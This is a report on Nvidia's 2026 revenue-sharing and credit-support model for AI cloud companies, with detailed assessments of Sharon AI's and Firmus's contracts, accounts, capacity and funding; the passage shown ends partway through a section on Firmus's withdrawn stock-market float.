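# Sharon AI and Firmus: the first cloud companies to use Nvidia's revenue-sharing model for GPUs

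## What Nvidia offered AI cloud companies in July 2026

Sharon AI and Firmus Technologies are cloud companies that rent out computing power for artificial intelligence. In mid-2026 they became the first publicly named users of a new business model from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors. Under this model, a cloud company buys Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia makes a commitment that helps the company borrow the money to buy it. In return, Nvidia receives a share of what the company earns from renting out the hardware.

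The hardware is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was first designed to draw images but also suits AI because it can do many simple calculations at once. Developers need GPUs to train AI models and for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests. Large models need many GPUs, so operators link thousands into clusters, with networking, storage and cooling to match. Nvidia calls a data centre built for this an AI factory, and DSX is its reference design for one. The industry usually measures these sites in megawatts of electric power. Based on the figures for the Sharon AI and Firmus projects, one megawatt can power roughly 500 GPUs.

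A neocloud is a cloud company whose main business is renting out GPUs for AI work. Dina (2026), in *Huang*, made debt central to the definition, describing neoclouds as companies that borrow heavily to buy Nvidia chips and then rent out the computing power. Nvidia prefers the term "AI clouds". Customers rent working machines for anything from a few months to several years, and the neocloud handles the site, electricity and installation. Many customers are AI natives, companies whose product is built on AI models.

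Sharon AI, formally SharonAI Holdings, is a Nasdaq-listed Australian neocloud that works with data-centre operators and equipment makers to install its GPUs. Its agreement with Nvidia covers up to 40,000 GB300 GPUs, from the Blackwell Ultra generation, in 72 megawatts of new capacity in Australia.

Firmus is an unlisted company in which Nvidia already owns shares. It is Australian by some accounts and Singapore-based by others. It is building a campus on Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, and expects the site to reach 360 megawatts and hold up to 170,000 Nvidia GPUs.

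### Why lenders hesitate

A neocloud spends most of its money before it earns any, because it can't charge rent until it has put down deposits for equipment, found a building with enough electricity, and paid for, installed and tested the GPUs. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 26 August 2026, Nvidia put its revenue from a gigawatt of Blackwell systems at about $25 billion. At that rate, 72 megawatts would hold roughly $1.8 billion of Nvidia equipment, not including the building or the power supply. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and Sharon AI's actual bill may differ.

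Few young companies have that kind of money, so they need lenders. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the resulting problem as circular. Lenders want to see a customer contract. To win the customer, the neocloud needs equity capital to show it can pay the deposits. But equity investors want the customer and lenders in place first, and data-centre operators are reluctant to lease space to a tenant that has neither.

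A signed contract does not necessarily break the circle, because the lender still has to judge whether the customer will be able to pay. Lenders prefer take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. Sharon AI has one worth $950 million over five years, according to MarketBeat. Suppose, though, that a start-up with enough cash for two years signs a five-year contract. Payments for the last three years then depend on investors who have not yet decided whether to fund the start-up again.

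For this reason, lenders have mostly lent against five-year take-or-pay contracts backed by an investment-grade company, one that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. That company is usually a hyperscaler, a giant cloud operator such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Nishball and colleagues reported that lenders are almost completely unwilling to finance other arrangements.

AI natives rarely fit it. Venture-backed start-ups may have plenty of cash, but they want large clusters on short contracts, so that they can reach their next funding round and then rent more. Inference providers, which run models for other companies, refuse to commit for longer than a year, according to the same analysis. Some neoclouds respond by asking short-term customers to pay in advance, occasionally for the whole contract, which solves the neocloud's financing problem but leaves the start-up to find the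 money upfront.

Lending to a neocloud with one-year contracts is a bet on GPU rental prices several years ahead. Those prices are hard to forecast because neoclouds and their customers negotiate in private and there is no active derivatives market. Nvidia also releases new hardware almost every year, which tends to lower the value of older hardware. Nishball and colleagues have some interest in stressing the shortage of information, because SemiAnalysis sells a GPU price index and advises lenders, but Nvidia's managers agree with their central point. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told analysts in August that lenders typically require a single long-term customer guarantee before they will finance a data centre independently. According to Outlook Business' *Nvidia’s Q2 FY27 revenue rose 106% year-on-year to $96.2 billion*, Jensen Huang, the chief executive, said that many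 of these companies are not investment grade and lack the track record to raise capital cheaply.

Credit support is a way around this. A financially stronger company makes a commitment that the lender can rely on, which makes the lender more willing to fund the weaker company.

### From Sharon AI's agreement to a general offer

Nvidia had signed at least one such agreement before it announced the model to the market. Sharon AI's agreement is dated 8 June 2026, and Sharon AI announced it on 12 June as a six-year collaboration with "a revenue‑sharing and credit‑support model". Firmus announced its Batam project on 29 June. Nvidia announced the model generally on 1 July, in a blog post that Kress co-wrote, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Pairs Revenue Sharing With Credit Support to Finance AI Cloud Buildouts*.

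Parts of the July post match Sharon AI's June release almost word for word, including the description of Nvidia's share as a "recurring, usage-linked earnings stream". Nvidia seems to have taken the language of a deal it had already made and turned it into a standing offer.

Under Nvidia's offer, AI cloud companies buy Nvidia systems and use them to sell cloud services to AI natives, enterprises and software vendors. Nvidia earns its "standard product revenue", the normal price of the hardware, plus a share of the cloud revenue on what it called the supported capacity. The share therefore applies only to cloud revenue from the GPUs that the agreement covers.

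Nvidia justified the model mainly by the needs of the renters. It argued that as AI moves from development into everyday use, demand shifts towards data centres that run inference continuously. Emerging AI companies, it said, had struggled to get access to these data centres, and even their long-term commitments had not been enough to secure financing. Under the new model, they could rent capacity without waiting for someone to choose a site, obtain power, and build and switch on the machines. Nvidia named Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI as examples of the demand. It also said that it would benefit from faster adoption of its platform and from income that continues after the sale.

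In August, Kress added another reason, saying that neoclouds have many potential customers and that, under this structure, they don't have to promise the entire site to a single customer to satisfy a lender.

Nvidia had a further motive that it did not spell out in the July post. Its biggest customers, the hyperscalers, increasingly design their own chips, and Quartz saw the model as a response to that competition. Nishball and colleagues likewise counted a broader base of buyers among the model's objectives, and they expect Nvidia to gain far more from that than from the revenue share. This is plausible given that Kress said the model could bring in billions of dollars over the medium to long term, while Nvidia had just reported $96 billion of revenue in a single quarter. Nvidia probably gains more from an extra hardware sale to a company that could not otherwise have borrowed than from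 a share of that company's revenue.

Nvidia did not say in the post what percentage of revenue it would take, so cloud companies could not tell how much the support would cost them. It also did not give the conditions for taking part or say what form the credit support would take, such as a loan guarantee or a promise to rent unsold GPUs. On 2 July, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers to take a cut of AI cloud revenue* noted that Nvidia's partners had not disclosed the percentages either.

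Kress explained how the support works on Nvidia's August call. Nvidia itself makes a take-or-pay commitment on part of the site's capacity, which amounts to a minimum revenue guarantee. It also shares in the revenue above that minimum. For Sharon AI, the guarantee is $4.88 billion over six years. Kress added in written comments, quoted at length in Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*, that Nvidia takes part in the revenue share only "where certain criteria are met". She did not list the criteria there.

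Nvidia called Sharon AI and Firmus "among the first" companies to work with it on the model. Nishball and colleagues wrote in early July that many other neoclouds had such guarantees that were not yet public. Chipmakers had promised to take unsold capacity before. Nvidia backed $6.3 billion of capacity at CoreWeave, a much larger neocloud, in September 2025, and its competitor AMD offered to rent back GPUs from several cloud companies the same year. Nvidia's 2026 offer was new because it combined such a promise with a share of revenue and went to the market at large.

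### The cloud company still buys the GPUs

Under Nvidia's revenue-sharing model, the cloud companies buy the hardware and Nvidia collects its standard product revenue. The arrangement is not a loan. Some early coverage gave the impression that Nvidia would supply GPUs first and collect the money later. The Next Web's *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (2026) does this in its headline and in an opening sentence about sharing revenue "rather than paying the full cost upfront", although it explains the terms correctly further down. *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers* (Chen, 2026) was more accurate from the start, describing financial guarantees in exchange for a share of cloud revenue.

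In August, Kress said, "We're not making loans." She explained that Nvidia is paid for the hardware and also receives a share of the rental revenue. Independent lenders still judge each project on its merits.

In rough outline, the neocloud buys the GPUs with equity from investors and loans from banks or credit funds. Customers then pay it rent, which it uses to cover its running costs and debt payments. If the rent exceeds the agreed minimum, Nvidia receives part of the excess. If the neocloud cannot find enough customers at that level, it can call on Nvidia to take the capacity at the minimum, and this income lets it keep paying its lenders. According to Nishball and colleagues, Nvidia does not have to provide any cash upfront, and neither side intends the guarantee to be used.

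So the neocloud owns the GPUs and owes the debt, as it would after an ordinary purchase, but it also has Nvidia's guarantee and gives up part of its revenue in return. A company that cannot borrow without the guarantee might otherwise have no cluster. A company that already has a creditworthy customer for the full six years would have no reason to share its revenue.

Part of the confusion probably comes from mixing up the cloud companies and their customers. AI-native companies that rent from Sharon AI or Firmus avoid the cost of buying hardware, but Sharon AI and Firmus still bear it.

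The July model is also separate from other help that Nvidia gives its customers. Nvidia guarantees some AI clouds' data-centre leases, with a maximum exposure of $3.5 billion at the end of July, according to figures that Peddie reproduced. In August it announced separate partnerships with six large financial institutions, aiming to bring in outside capital to pay for AI infrastructure. It also buys shares in AI companies. These arrangements have different terms and beneficiaries, but all of them add to the accusation of circular financing, meaning that Nvidia props up demand for its own products.

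### Conditions and a reported pause

A *Wall Street Journal* report, which Sophia summarised for Reuters on 27 August, revealed some of the conditions missing from the July post. Nvidia had told some cloud companies that they could rent the GPUs only to customers it approved, and had signalled that it preferred the capacity to go to several smaller AI firms rather than one large one. That preference fits the purpose Nvidia stated in July, since a single large tenant would do little to widen access. But some prospective partners resented how much control Nvidia would have over whom they could serve.

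According to the same report, Nvidia employees worried that the model could draw antitrust scrutiny, and the company had paused some deals the week before. Nvidia was considering whether to revamp the model or fold it into another programme. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that the model "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand", but neither confirmed nor denied that some deals had been paused.

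The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources and did not identify the deals. As of 28 August, neither Sharon AI nor Firmus had said publicly whether its agreement was among them (The Next Web, *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July*, 2026).

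## Assessing the company: Sharon AI's business and accounts

Nvidia's commitment makes Sharon AI's future revenue easier to predict, but Sharon AI still has to install the GPUs, keep them running and repay its lenders. It had little experience of doing this on a large scale. At the end of 2025 it was running 411 GPUs, about 1% of the number its agreement with Nvidia covers, and all but 16 were models Nvidia had released in 2022 or earlier.

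### How Sharon AI makes money

Sharon AI buys GPU systems, installs them in other companies' data centres in Australia and New Zealand, and rents out the computing power. It leases the space for several years at a time. According to Sharon AI's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to US regulators, leasing lets it expand without the cost and delay of building its own data centres. But leasing also makes it dependent on its landlords' schedules. On Sharon AI's *Q2 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), held on 6 August, chief executive James Manning named hardware deliveries and data-centre readiness as the main risks to the revenue forecast.

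Until 2025, most of Sharon AI's customers paid only for what they used, and many came through online marketplaces that pool GPUs from different owners. The company has since moved mostly to the take-or-pay contracts that lenders prefer.

A typical contract begins with a deposit, which helps to pay for the hardware order. Sharon AI wants this to be 10% to 20% of the contract's value. The GPUs arrive about three months later, when the final payment to the supplier is due, and installation takes another two to four weeks. The customer starts making monthly payments in about the fifth month. Sharon AI expects its GPUs to have a useful life of about six years, so a five-year contract leaves roughly one year to rent them to someone else, probably at a lower price. Nvidia's six-year commitment would cover their whole useful life.

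Sharon AI's pitch to governments and regulated industries is that their data stays in Australian data centres, under Australian privacy law. But SharonAI Holdings is a Delaware company, and US law can require American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. Most of the business Sharon AI had signed by August came from international companies, including an Indian cloud provider and a "global AI lab". Those customers may care less about Australian privacy law than about finding many GPUs with the electricity to run them, which Manning described as scarce everywhere.

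### The companies it relies on

NEXTDC, an Australian data-centre operator, is Sharon AI's main landlord. At the start of 2026, all 54 megawatts of capacity that Sharon AI had secured came from NEXTDC, 40 of them at one site in Melbourne. NEXTDC also provides cooling, network connections and electricity at wholesale rates. World Wide Technology, an American technology services company, buys, tests and installs the hardware.

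VAST Data provides the storage system, and Sharon AI has committed to 600 petabytes, enough for about 100,000 GPUs. Manning expects storage to help keep customers, because moving petabytes of data to another cloud is slow and expensive. Customers are also asking for more storage. The AI lab's contract calls for 10 petabytes per 1,000 GPUs, compared with about three in the standard design.

Cisco supplies networking equipment, and its sales staff are supposed to offer Sharon AI's services to businesses and governments in Australia and New Zealand. Digital Alpha, an investment firm with close ties to Cisco, has put money into Sharon AI.

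Because these companies do so much of the work, Sharon AI can grow without hiring as many engineers. It mainly contributes the software that runs the clusters, the customer contracts and its status as an Nvidia Cloud Partner, which it gained in December 2024. According to its annual report, only three such partners operated in Australia. The status brings referrals from Nvidia, early information about new products and easier access to GPUs, but these advantages depend on Nvidia's continued approval.

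The annual report also called Nvidia "a strategic shareholder". Two weeks later Sharon AI withdrew the statement and said that Nvidia held none of its shares, according to Bleecker Street Research's *SharonAI (SHAZ)*, a highly critical report from the spring of 2026. Bleecker Street is a short seller, which profits if Sharon AI's share price falls, so its conclusions should be treated with caution. But the error was in Sharon AI's own filing and concerned its most important business relationship.

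### From data storage to Nasdaq

Manning and his co-founders set up SharonAI, Inc. in Delaware in February 2024. Within five months it had bought two Australian companies whose main business was storing data across networks of computers. Bleecker Street reported that the sellers included Manning and two other insiders, Nicholas Hughes-Jones and Andrew Leece, who were effectively selling their own companies to one they controlled. Sharon AI bought 192 GPUs in the second half of 2024 and launched its cloud platform in February 2025.

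At first Sharon AI also planned to develop data centres in the United States. In January 2025 it formed a joint venture with New Era Energy & Digital to develop a site in western Texas with its own gas-fired power plant. By December it had decided to concentrate on renting out GPUs, and it sold its half of the venture to New Era for $70 million in cash, shares and a promissory note.

That same month, Sharon AI merged with Roth CH Acquisition Co., a publicly traded shell company, which put Sharon AI's shares on the over-the-counter market. It moved to Nasdaq in February 2026 and raised $125 million by selling new shares. Chief executive Wolfgang Schubert had resigned on 22 January, and the board had given his job to Manning, the non-executive chairman, who owned more than 10% of the company.

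Manning had founded and run Mawson Infrastructure Group, a bitcoin miner. According to Bleecker Street, Manning repeatedly raised Mawson's targets for computing capacity during 2022, and the company had met none of them by the time he stepped down as chief executive in May 2023. Mawson has alleged in court that Manning had it pay about A$11.5 million to a shipping company without disclosing his financial interest in that company. Sharon AI has disclosed that it paid the same shipping company $167,638 in 2024. Sharon AI's schedule requires it to expand even faster than Mawson was supposed to, so Mawson's missed targets matter to anyone lending against that schedule.

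### The accounts to June 2026

Quartr's *SharonAI (SHAZ) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) reports 2025 revenue of $1.57 million, up from $438,000 in 2024, and a net loss of $39.6 million. About $26 million of that loss came from a change in the value of convertible notes, according to edgar.tools' *SharonAI Holdings Inc*, a summary of the company's filings.

The same item had a much larger effect in the second quarter of 2026. Sharon AI (2026) reported revenue of $1.9 million and a net loss of $430.4 million. Non-cash items made up $423.8 million of the loss, including $400.4 million from convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares.

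Suppose an investor lends $100 and can exchange the loan for ten shares. If the share price rises from $10 to $15, those shares are worth $150. A company that records its notes at fair value, as Sharon AI does, then reports a loss of about $50, even though it has paid nothing. Most of Sharon AI's loss arose this way, from a rise in its own share price. Existing shareholders still bear a cost, because the noteholders can get new shares for less than the market price.

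Without the non-cash items, the loss was about $6.6 million, which is a better guide to what the company was spending. Sharon AI instead highlighted its adjusted EBITDA of $0.6 million, which measures profit before interest, tax, depreciation and various unusual items. The company left in a $6.5 million gain on New Era shares. Without it, adjusted EBITDA would have been a loss of about $5.9 million.

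Sharon AI had $1.86 billion in cash on 30 June, up from $71 million six months earlier, almost entirely because it had sold shares and convertible notes. It had paid about $303 million in advance for equipment, software and leases, while the property and equipment it already owned was worth only $26 million. Its operations brought in $23.2 million of cash in the first half of the year, but only because customers had paid $143.9 million in deposits, mostly for services it had yet to provide. Without those deposits, operations would have used about $120 million.

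The quarterly figures are unaudited, and the annual report mentions a "previously identified material weakness" in the company's financial controls, meaning a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed. Sharon AI had plenty of money by June, but its accounts offered almost no evidence of how profitable a large cluster would be. However, *What Does Sharon AI Do?* (Sean, 2026) reports that revenue rose to $9.9 million in the third quarter.

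### Who has signed up

Sharon AI announced five large contracts between April and early August 2026. The agreement with Nvidia is by far the biggest.

| Customer | Announced | Value | Term | GPUs and location, where disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESDS, an Indian cloud company | April | $1.25 billion | 5 years | About 8,200 B300s in Australia |
| Global technology company | May | $950 million | 5 years | Several sites in Australia |
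| Nvidia | June | $4.88 billion | 6 years | Up to 40,000 GB300s in Australia |
| Global AI lab | July | $1.32 billion | 5 years | New Zealand |
| Global AI platform | August | $373 million | 5 years | 2,048 B300s |

It had also signed smaller contracts, together worth roughly $50 million, with the Australian design-software company Canva and another cloud company, GMI Cloud.

Manning said that the AI platform would pay a record price of more than $4 per GPU-hour. The figures in the table support a price above $4. If all 2,048 GPUs run around the clock for five years, they provide about 90 million GPU-hours, and dividing the contract's value by that total gives $4.16 per GPU-hour. The same calculation for ESDS gives about $3.50. The two contracts may include different amounts of storage and other services, but the difference is consistent with Manning's statement that rental prices were rising.

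Sharon AI has not named the technology company, the AI lab or the AI platform, which together account for $2.6 billion. Lenders may learn the names in confidence, but outside investors cannot judge whether these customers will be able to pay for five years. Sharon AI has announced that the technology company accepted the first phase of its deployment, which triggered the release of cash held in escrow.

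### Whether ESDS can pay

ESDS is the customer whose finances outsiders can examine most easily, and its revenue and profit look far too small for the contract. It runs data centres in four Indian cities. According to Bleecker Street, which cited ESDS's annual report, it had revenue of $39.9 million and net profit of about $5.8 million in the year to March 2025. The contract with Sharon AI requires it to pay an average of $250 million a year, more than six times that revenue.

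ESDS must also provide $140 million in letters of credit, which are promises by a bank to pay if the customer does not. That is about twice the $69.5 million or so that ESDS's total assets were worth in March 2025. A bank would normally want collateral or another guarantor before issuing them. Even if the letters are in place, they would cover less than seven months of average payments. ESDS has also been trying to list its shares in India, but it was seeking to raise only about $76 million.

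It's also unclear what ESDS would do with the GPUs. In its marketing, ESDS urges Indian organisations to keep their data in India, and many of its customers are banks, which must store payment data there. ESDS could rent the Australian capacity to other customers, but its ability to pay Sharon AI would then depend largely on those customers' ability to pay ESDS. Bleecker Street found no public statement about the deal from ESDS's chief executive, Piyush Somani.

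The US broker Compass Point, by contrast, considered ESDS a high-quality customer in April, and the ESDS contract made up 76% of its estimate of the value of Sharon AI's shares. But its argument, as Bleecker Street quoted it, rested on how useful the contract would be in persuading lenders, and did not show where ESDS would get $250 million a year. Unless ESDS has a wealthy backer or has already found customers of its own, there is a serious risk that it will not pay in full.

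If this contract had failed in April, the effect would have been devastating, because ESDS accounted for about 96% of the value of Sharon AI's contracts. By August its share had fallen to 14%, mainly because of the agreement with Nvidia, which has far more money than ESDS. Sharon AI would still have to find another customer for about 8,200 GPUs, but it might charge that customer more if rental prices stayed at their August level.

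### Capacity and total contract value

Sharon AI's secured capacity has grown as quickly as its list of customers, from 54 megawatts at the start of 2026 to 132 in July and 212 on 6 August, after it added 80 megawatts in Australia. These figures cover space and electricity that data-centre operators have agreed to provide by the end of 2027, so they are a poor guide to how many GPUs are running. In the spring, Bleecker Street estimated that about 2 megawatts were connected.

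Customers had signed up for 120 of the 212 megawatts by August. Nvidia's agreement covers 72 of those, and other customers account for the remaining 48. Sharon AI had said in July that 116 megawatts were "contracted to end customers". That figure must include Nvidia, even though Sharon AI intends to rent most of Nvidia's capacity to other companies.

Nvidia's share is similar in total contract value, the figure Sharon AI puts at the top of its results. In August the total was about $8.8 billion, with Nvidia accounting for about 55% and Nvidia and ESDS together for 70%. This makes Sharon AI unusually dependent on Nvidia, which is also its main supplier of GPUs and sends it customers. By November the total had reached about $9.6 billion, according to Sean, who noted that it includes Nvidia's part at the guaranteed price. When another company rents some of those GPUs, adding its full contract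 value to the total would count the same capacity twice.

Total contract value is the amount customers have committed to spend over the full term of their contracts. Sharon AI can't record it as revenue until it provides the service, and the total can fall if a customer cancels or renegotiates. The AI platform's $373 million averages about $75 million a year, and BTW Media (2026) reported that none of it would arrive before the first quarter of 2027. BTW Media also observed that Sharon AI was signing contracts faster than it was showing evidence of working hardware and customer payments.

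If all the contracts signed by August were running at once, they would bring in about $1.6 billion a year, roughly 200 times Sharon AI's annualised second-quarter revenue. Sharon AI would have to use that money to pay for data-centre space, electricity, staff and interest, and to recover the cost of the GPUs before they became obsolete.

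## Assessing the company: Firmus's business and backers

In November 2026 Firmus was running about 46 megawatts of capacity, many times what Bleecker Street estimated for Sharon AI in the spring. It had Meta and OpenAI as customers. In October it had tried and failed to raise $5 billion on the Australian stock market. Firmus has more operating experience than Sharon AI, but it also has much larger bills to pay.

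### From bitcoin to GPUs

Oliver Curtis, Tim Rosenfield and Jonathan Levee founded Firmus in 2019 to mine bitcoin, according to Information Age's *Australian data centre company Firmus scraps ASX float* (2026). Bitcoin miners run computers around the clock, so their profits depend heavily on the cost of electricity and cooling. Firmus developed its own cooling system, and Rosenfield told Intelligent CIO APAC that the founders soon saw uses for it outside cryptocurrency.

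Capital Brief's *‘Nobody cares about energy efficiency’* says Firmus stopped mining bitcoin in 2022, while Information Age says it moved into AI data centres in 2024. Both may be right, since the company could have sold other data-centre services in between. Firmus has also used the name Sustainable Metal Cloud. Curtis and Rosenfield are now co-chief executives.

Some reports call Firmus Australian and others call it Singaporean because it has had bases in both countries. It started in Tasmania, moved its headquarters to Singapore and later registered an office in Sydney, according to Capital Brief's *Data centre upstart Firmus secures Sydney office ahead of closely watched IPO*. Reports still disagreed about the location of its headquarters in late 2026. Information Age placed them in Tasmania, while *What Does Firmus Do?* (Sean, 2026) placed them in Sydney.

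Like Sharon AI, Firmus rents out reserved GPU capacity on multi-year take-or-pay contracts. It is also an Nvidia Cloud Partner, and GO Markets' *Top 5 ASX IPO candidates in 2026* (2026) notes that it has joined Lepton, Nvidia's marketplace for GPU capacity.

### How the cooling works

Almost all the electricity a GPU uses turns into heat. Most data centres have traditionally removed this heat with chilled air, which takes a lot of extra electricity for fans and refrigeration. Firmus's original design used immersion cooling, in which servers are submerged in a tank of liquid that does not conduct electricity. Pumps carry the heated liquid to a heat exchanger, and a separate water circuit takes the heat outside. Liquid carries far more heat than the same volume of air, so the servers can sit closer together. Rosenfield said each tank could hold 100 kilowatts of equipment.

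The usual measure of a data centre's efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. Rosenfield claimed a PUE of 1.03, which means the rest of the site would need only three units of electricity for every 100 the computers used.

A PUE of 1.03 would cut total electricity use by about 31% compared with an ordinary site with a PUE of 1.5, but by only 14% compared with a well-run site with a PUE of 1.2. Firmus's advantage therefore shrinks as competitors adopt liquid cooling, and Capital Brief reported that some investors were asking whether this was already happening.

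Firmus used to make much bigger claims. In a 2022 promotional video that is no longer public, Curtis described the technology as "95% more energy efficient", with a quarter of the capital cost and one-twelfth of the land. The passage that Capital Brief quoted gives no baseline. The 95% cannot refer to total electricity, because the chips use most of it, but it might refer to the overhead alone. Cutting overhead from 60 units to three for every 100 that the servers use would save 95% of the overhead but only 36% of the total. Capital Brief found that Firmus has since moved to more measurable claims.

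The 1.03 PUE also comes from immersion tanks, a design Firmus is moving away from. Nvidia's latest rack systems instead pump coolant through metal plates attached to the chips. Firmus's current product, a modular liquid-cooled system called HyperCube, follows Nvidia's DSX design. In *Firmus / Sustainable Metal Cloud (SMC)*, a review for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel called most of the company's experience with immersion cooling "misguided, and now wasted". The PUE from the old tanks is weak evidence of the new halls' efficiency, and competitors can use Nvidia's design too.

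Both efficiency figures come from Firmus's own executives. Nanos and colleagues tested the company's cloud from a customer's point of view and did not measure its electricity use. A lender could largely check the figures by asking for a year of meter readings from a working site.

### How well the cloud works

Nanos and colleagues rated Firmus's cloud Silver, a tier they define as adequate but with noticeable gaps compared with Gold and Platinum. They were most impressed by how closely Firmus watches its hardware. Its software tracks details such as light levels in optical cables and uses machine learning to predict which parts will fail. Firmus also runs small training jobs on spare machines to find weak components before a customer does. It planned to promise customers 99.94% availability, which allows about five hours of downtime a year.

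The reviewers were less happy with the experience of using the cluster. Customers could reach it only through a virtual private network, which some government users might welcome but most AI developers would find a nuisance. A simple command to start work on one server took more than a minute because Firmus ran excessive health checks first. Firmus also hadn't set up the scheduling software with details of how the servers were connected, which help it place a job on machines close to each other.

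A competent team can fix these problems quickly. They would matter more to the smaller AI companies that Nvidia's revenue-sharing model is meant to serve than to a customer like Meta, which has plenty of engineers of its own.

### What is running and what is only planned

Dina (2026), in *Firmus seeks $5bn in its ASX float at a $10.5bn value*, counted seven Firmus AI factories in September, two of which were running. According to Sean's figures, those two provide 46 megawatts, and the other five would add about 865.

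| Site | Partner | Capacity | Known customer | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | CDC Data Centres | 42 MW | Meta | Running |
| Singapore | ST Telemedia Global Data Centres | About 4 MW | – | Running |
| Launceston, Tasmania | Tasmanian Government | 84 MW | – | In development |
| Batam, Indonesia | DayOne | 360 MW | Nvidia's revenue-sharing model applies | In development |
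| Two sites in Malaysia | – | Up to about 420 MW | OpenAI | In development |

The Melbourne hall probably houses the GPUs from a contract that Firmus announced in March. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed AI Startup Firmus Signs New Contract Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the multibillion-dollar deal covered about 18,400 GB300s for an unnamed global technology company. At roughly 500 GPUs per megawatt, they would need about 37 megawatts, close to the hall's capacity. The hall's customer is Meta, which also fits the description of the unnamed company.

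Firmus is developing a campus with two server halls in Launceston that is supposed to run on renewable energy. Baxtel's data-centre directory entry, *Firmus*, lists an investment of A$2.1 billion for the opening part of the first stage, with operations starting in 2026. The next part would be more than twice as large, and a second stage of 300 megawatts still needs final approval. Tasmania's cheap electricity is an advantage, and Nanos and colleagues largely credited it for the attractive prices Firmus planned to offer.

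Both Australian sites began as parts of a much larger plan, Project Southgate. In April, The Next Web's *Nvidia-backed Firmus targets $2bn ASX IPO* (2026) described a plan for 1.6 gigawatts across Australia by 2028. Firmus was to build it with CDC, the owner of the Melbourne hall, for about A$73 billion. In October CDC's founder, Greg Boorer, revealed that the two companies had abandoned the partnership because they were "misaligned". Curtis replied that they had agreed to end it earlier in the year.

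In mid-2026 NVIDIA was still describing AI factories in South Australia and New South Wales as part of Southgate, but Sean's November account of what Firmus is building includes neither state. Melbourne and the 84 megawatts in Launceston total 126 megawatts, about 8% of the original plan. Plans outside Australia have changed too. w.media's *AI infrastructure builder Firmus raises $280m in preparation for 2026 ASX listing* (2025) mentioned future sites in Thailand and India, but Sean lists neither. An announcement from Firmus is weak evidence that a site will be built unless the company also has land, electricity and a paying customer.

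### Compared with Sharon AI

In June Capital Brief grouped Firmus and Sharon AI together as companies willing to borrow heavily to fill sheds with Nvidia GPUs. The main difference is that Firmus designs and develops sites, while Sharon AI rents space in existing ones. Developing a site gives Firmus more control over cooling and running costs, but exposes it to building costs and delays that Sharon AI avoids by leasing. There has been little practical difference so far, because CDC owns the Melbourne hall and Firmus set up its Singapore operation through ST Telemedia. Firmus's working GPUs are therefore little evidence of whether it can build a large campus on time.

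### Customers and accounts

Firmus had revenue of $50.8 million in the year to June 2026 and lost $68.2 million, according to Sean. Only $1,327 came from Australia, so the Melbourne hall had earned practically nothing by the end of June. Most of the revenue came from Asia, presumably from the small operation in Singapore. The accounts therefore show that Firmus can run a small cluster for paying customers, but not yet what a hall ten times larger earns after rent, electricity and interest.

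Firmus's customers outside Batam are much stronger than most of Sharon AI's. Meta is highly profitable and has an investment-grade credit rating, which is what lenders want. In September OpenAI signed a multi-year agreement for dedicated capacity at the two Malaysian sites (Wang, 2026, *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity*). OpenAI is far better known than ESDS, Sharon AI's Indian customer, but it has huge spending commitments. Firmus also depends on very few customers, and losing either Meta or OpenAI would leave it with a large number of GPUs without a customer.

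The value of Firmus's contracts is unclear. The directors' letter in the annual accounts put future contracts with large technology companies at $19.4 billion, while the offer document for the float reportedly gave $72.8 billion. The larger figure may cover more types of contract, including Nvidia's commitment at Batam. The Business Times' *Australia’s AI startup Firmus and Singapore-based DayOne to build Indonesia data centre* (2026) reported that Firmus expected $25 billion to $30 billion from committed agreements over the first six years of the Batam partnership. Even if the directors' figure includes none of this, adding the full $30 billion leaves a gap of more than $23 billion. Before relying on either total, a lender should ask for a list of signed contracts, with the length of each and the customer's right to cancel.

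Firmus discloses less than Sharon AI. Sharon AI is listed on Nasdaq, so it has to publish quarterly results and report its important contracts to US regulators. Firmus is unlisted and has no such duty, so outsiders have to rely on its annual accounts and announcements, and on press reports about the offer document. This matters most for the Nvidia agreement, because Sharon AI's published terms may differ from those Firmus accepted.

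### Who has funded Firmus

Firmus reportedly raised A$280 million in June 2025 from institutions and wealthy individuals, partly to pay for the Tasmanian site. According to w.media, its backers by then included Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, and ST Telemedia, its partner in Singapore. Nvidia bought shares that September in a round that valued Firmus at about A$1.85 billion. The amounts grew quickly in 2026:

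| Month in 2026 | Type | Amount | Company valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Debt | $10 billion | – | Led by Blackstone |
| April | Shares | $505 million | $5.5 billion | Led by Coatue, with Nvidia |
| August | Shares | $2 billion | More than $10.5 billion | Coatue, Nvidia, Blackstone and Jane Street |
| October | Stock-market float, withdrawn | $5 billion sought | About $31 billion | – |

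*Nvidia-backed Firmus raises $505M at $5.5B valuation ahead of ASX IPO* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported the April round, which Firmus described as its last before listing. Firmus then raised four times as much in August, according to *Nvidia-backed Firmus raises $2bn more, doubling its value to over $10.5bn* (Dina, 2026). By then Blackstone was both a lender and a shareholder.

Firmus arranged the debt package about five months before Nvidia announced its revenue-sharing model, so it could evidently attract very large loans without Nvidia's credit support, although having Nvidia as a shareholder probably helped. The $10 billion is the most Firmus can borrow under the facility, and lenders normally release the money in stages as a project meets their conditions.

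### The failed float

Firmus planned to list on the Australian Securities Exchange in October at A$11 a share. That price would have valued it at A$43.7 billion, almost three times its August valuation and about 600 times its annual revenue. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks managing the sale, had suggested the company could be worth $65 billion to $90 billion.

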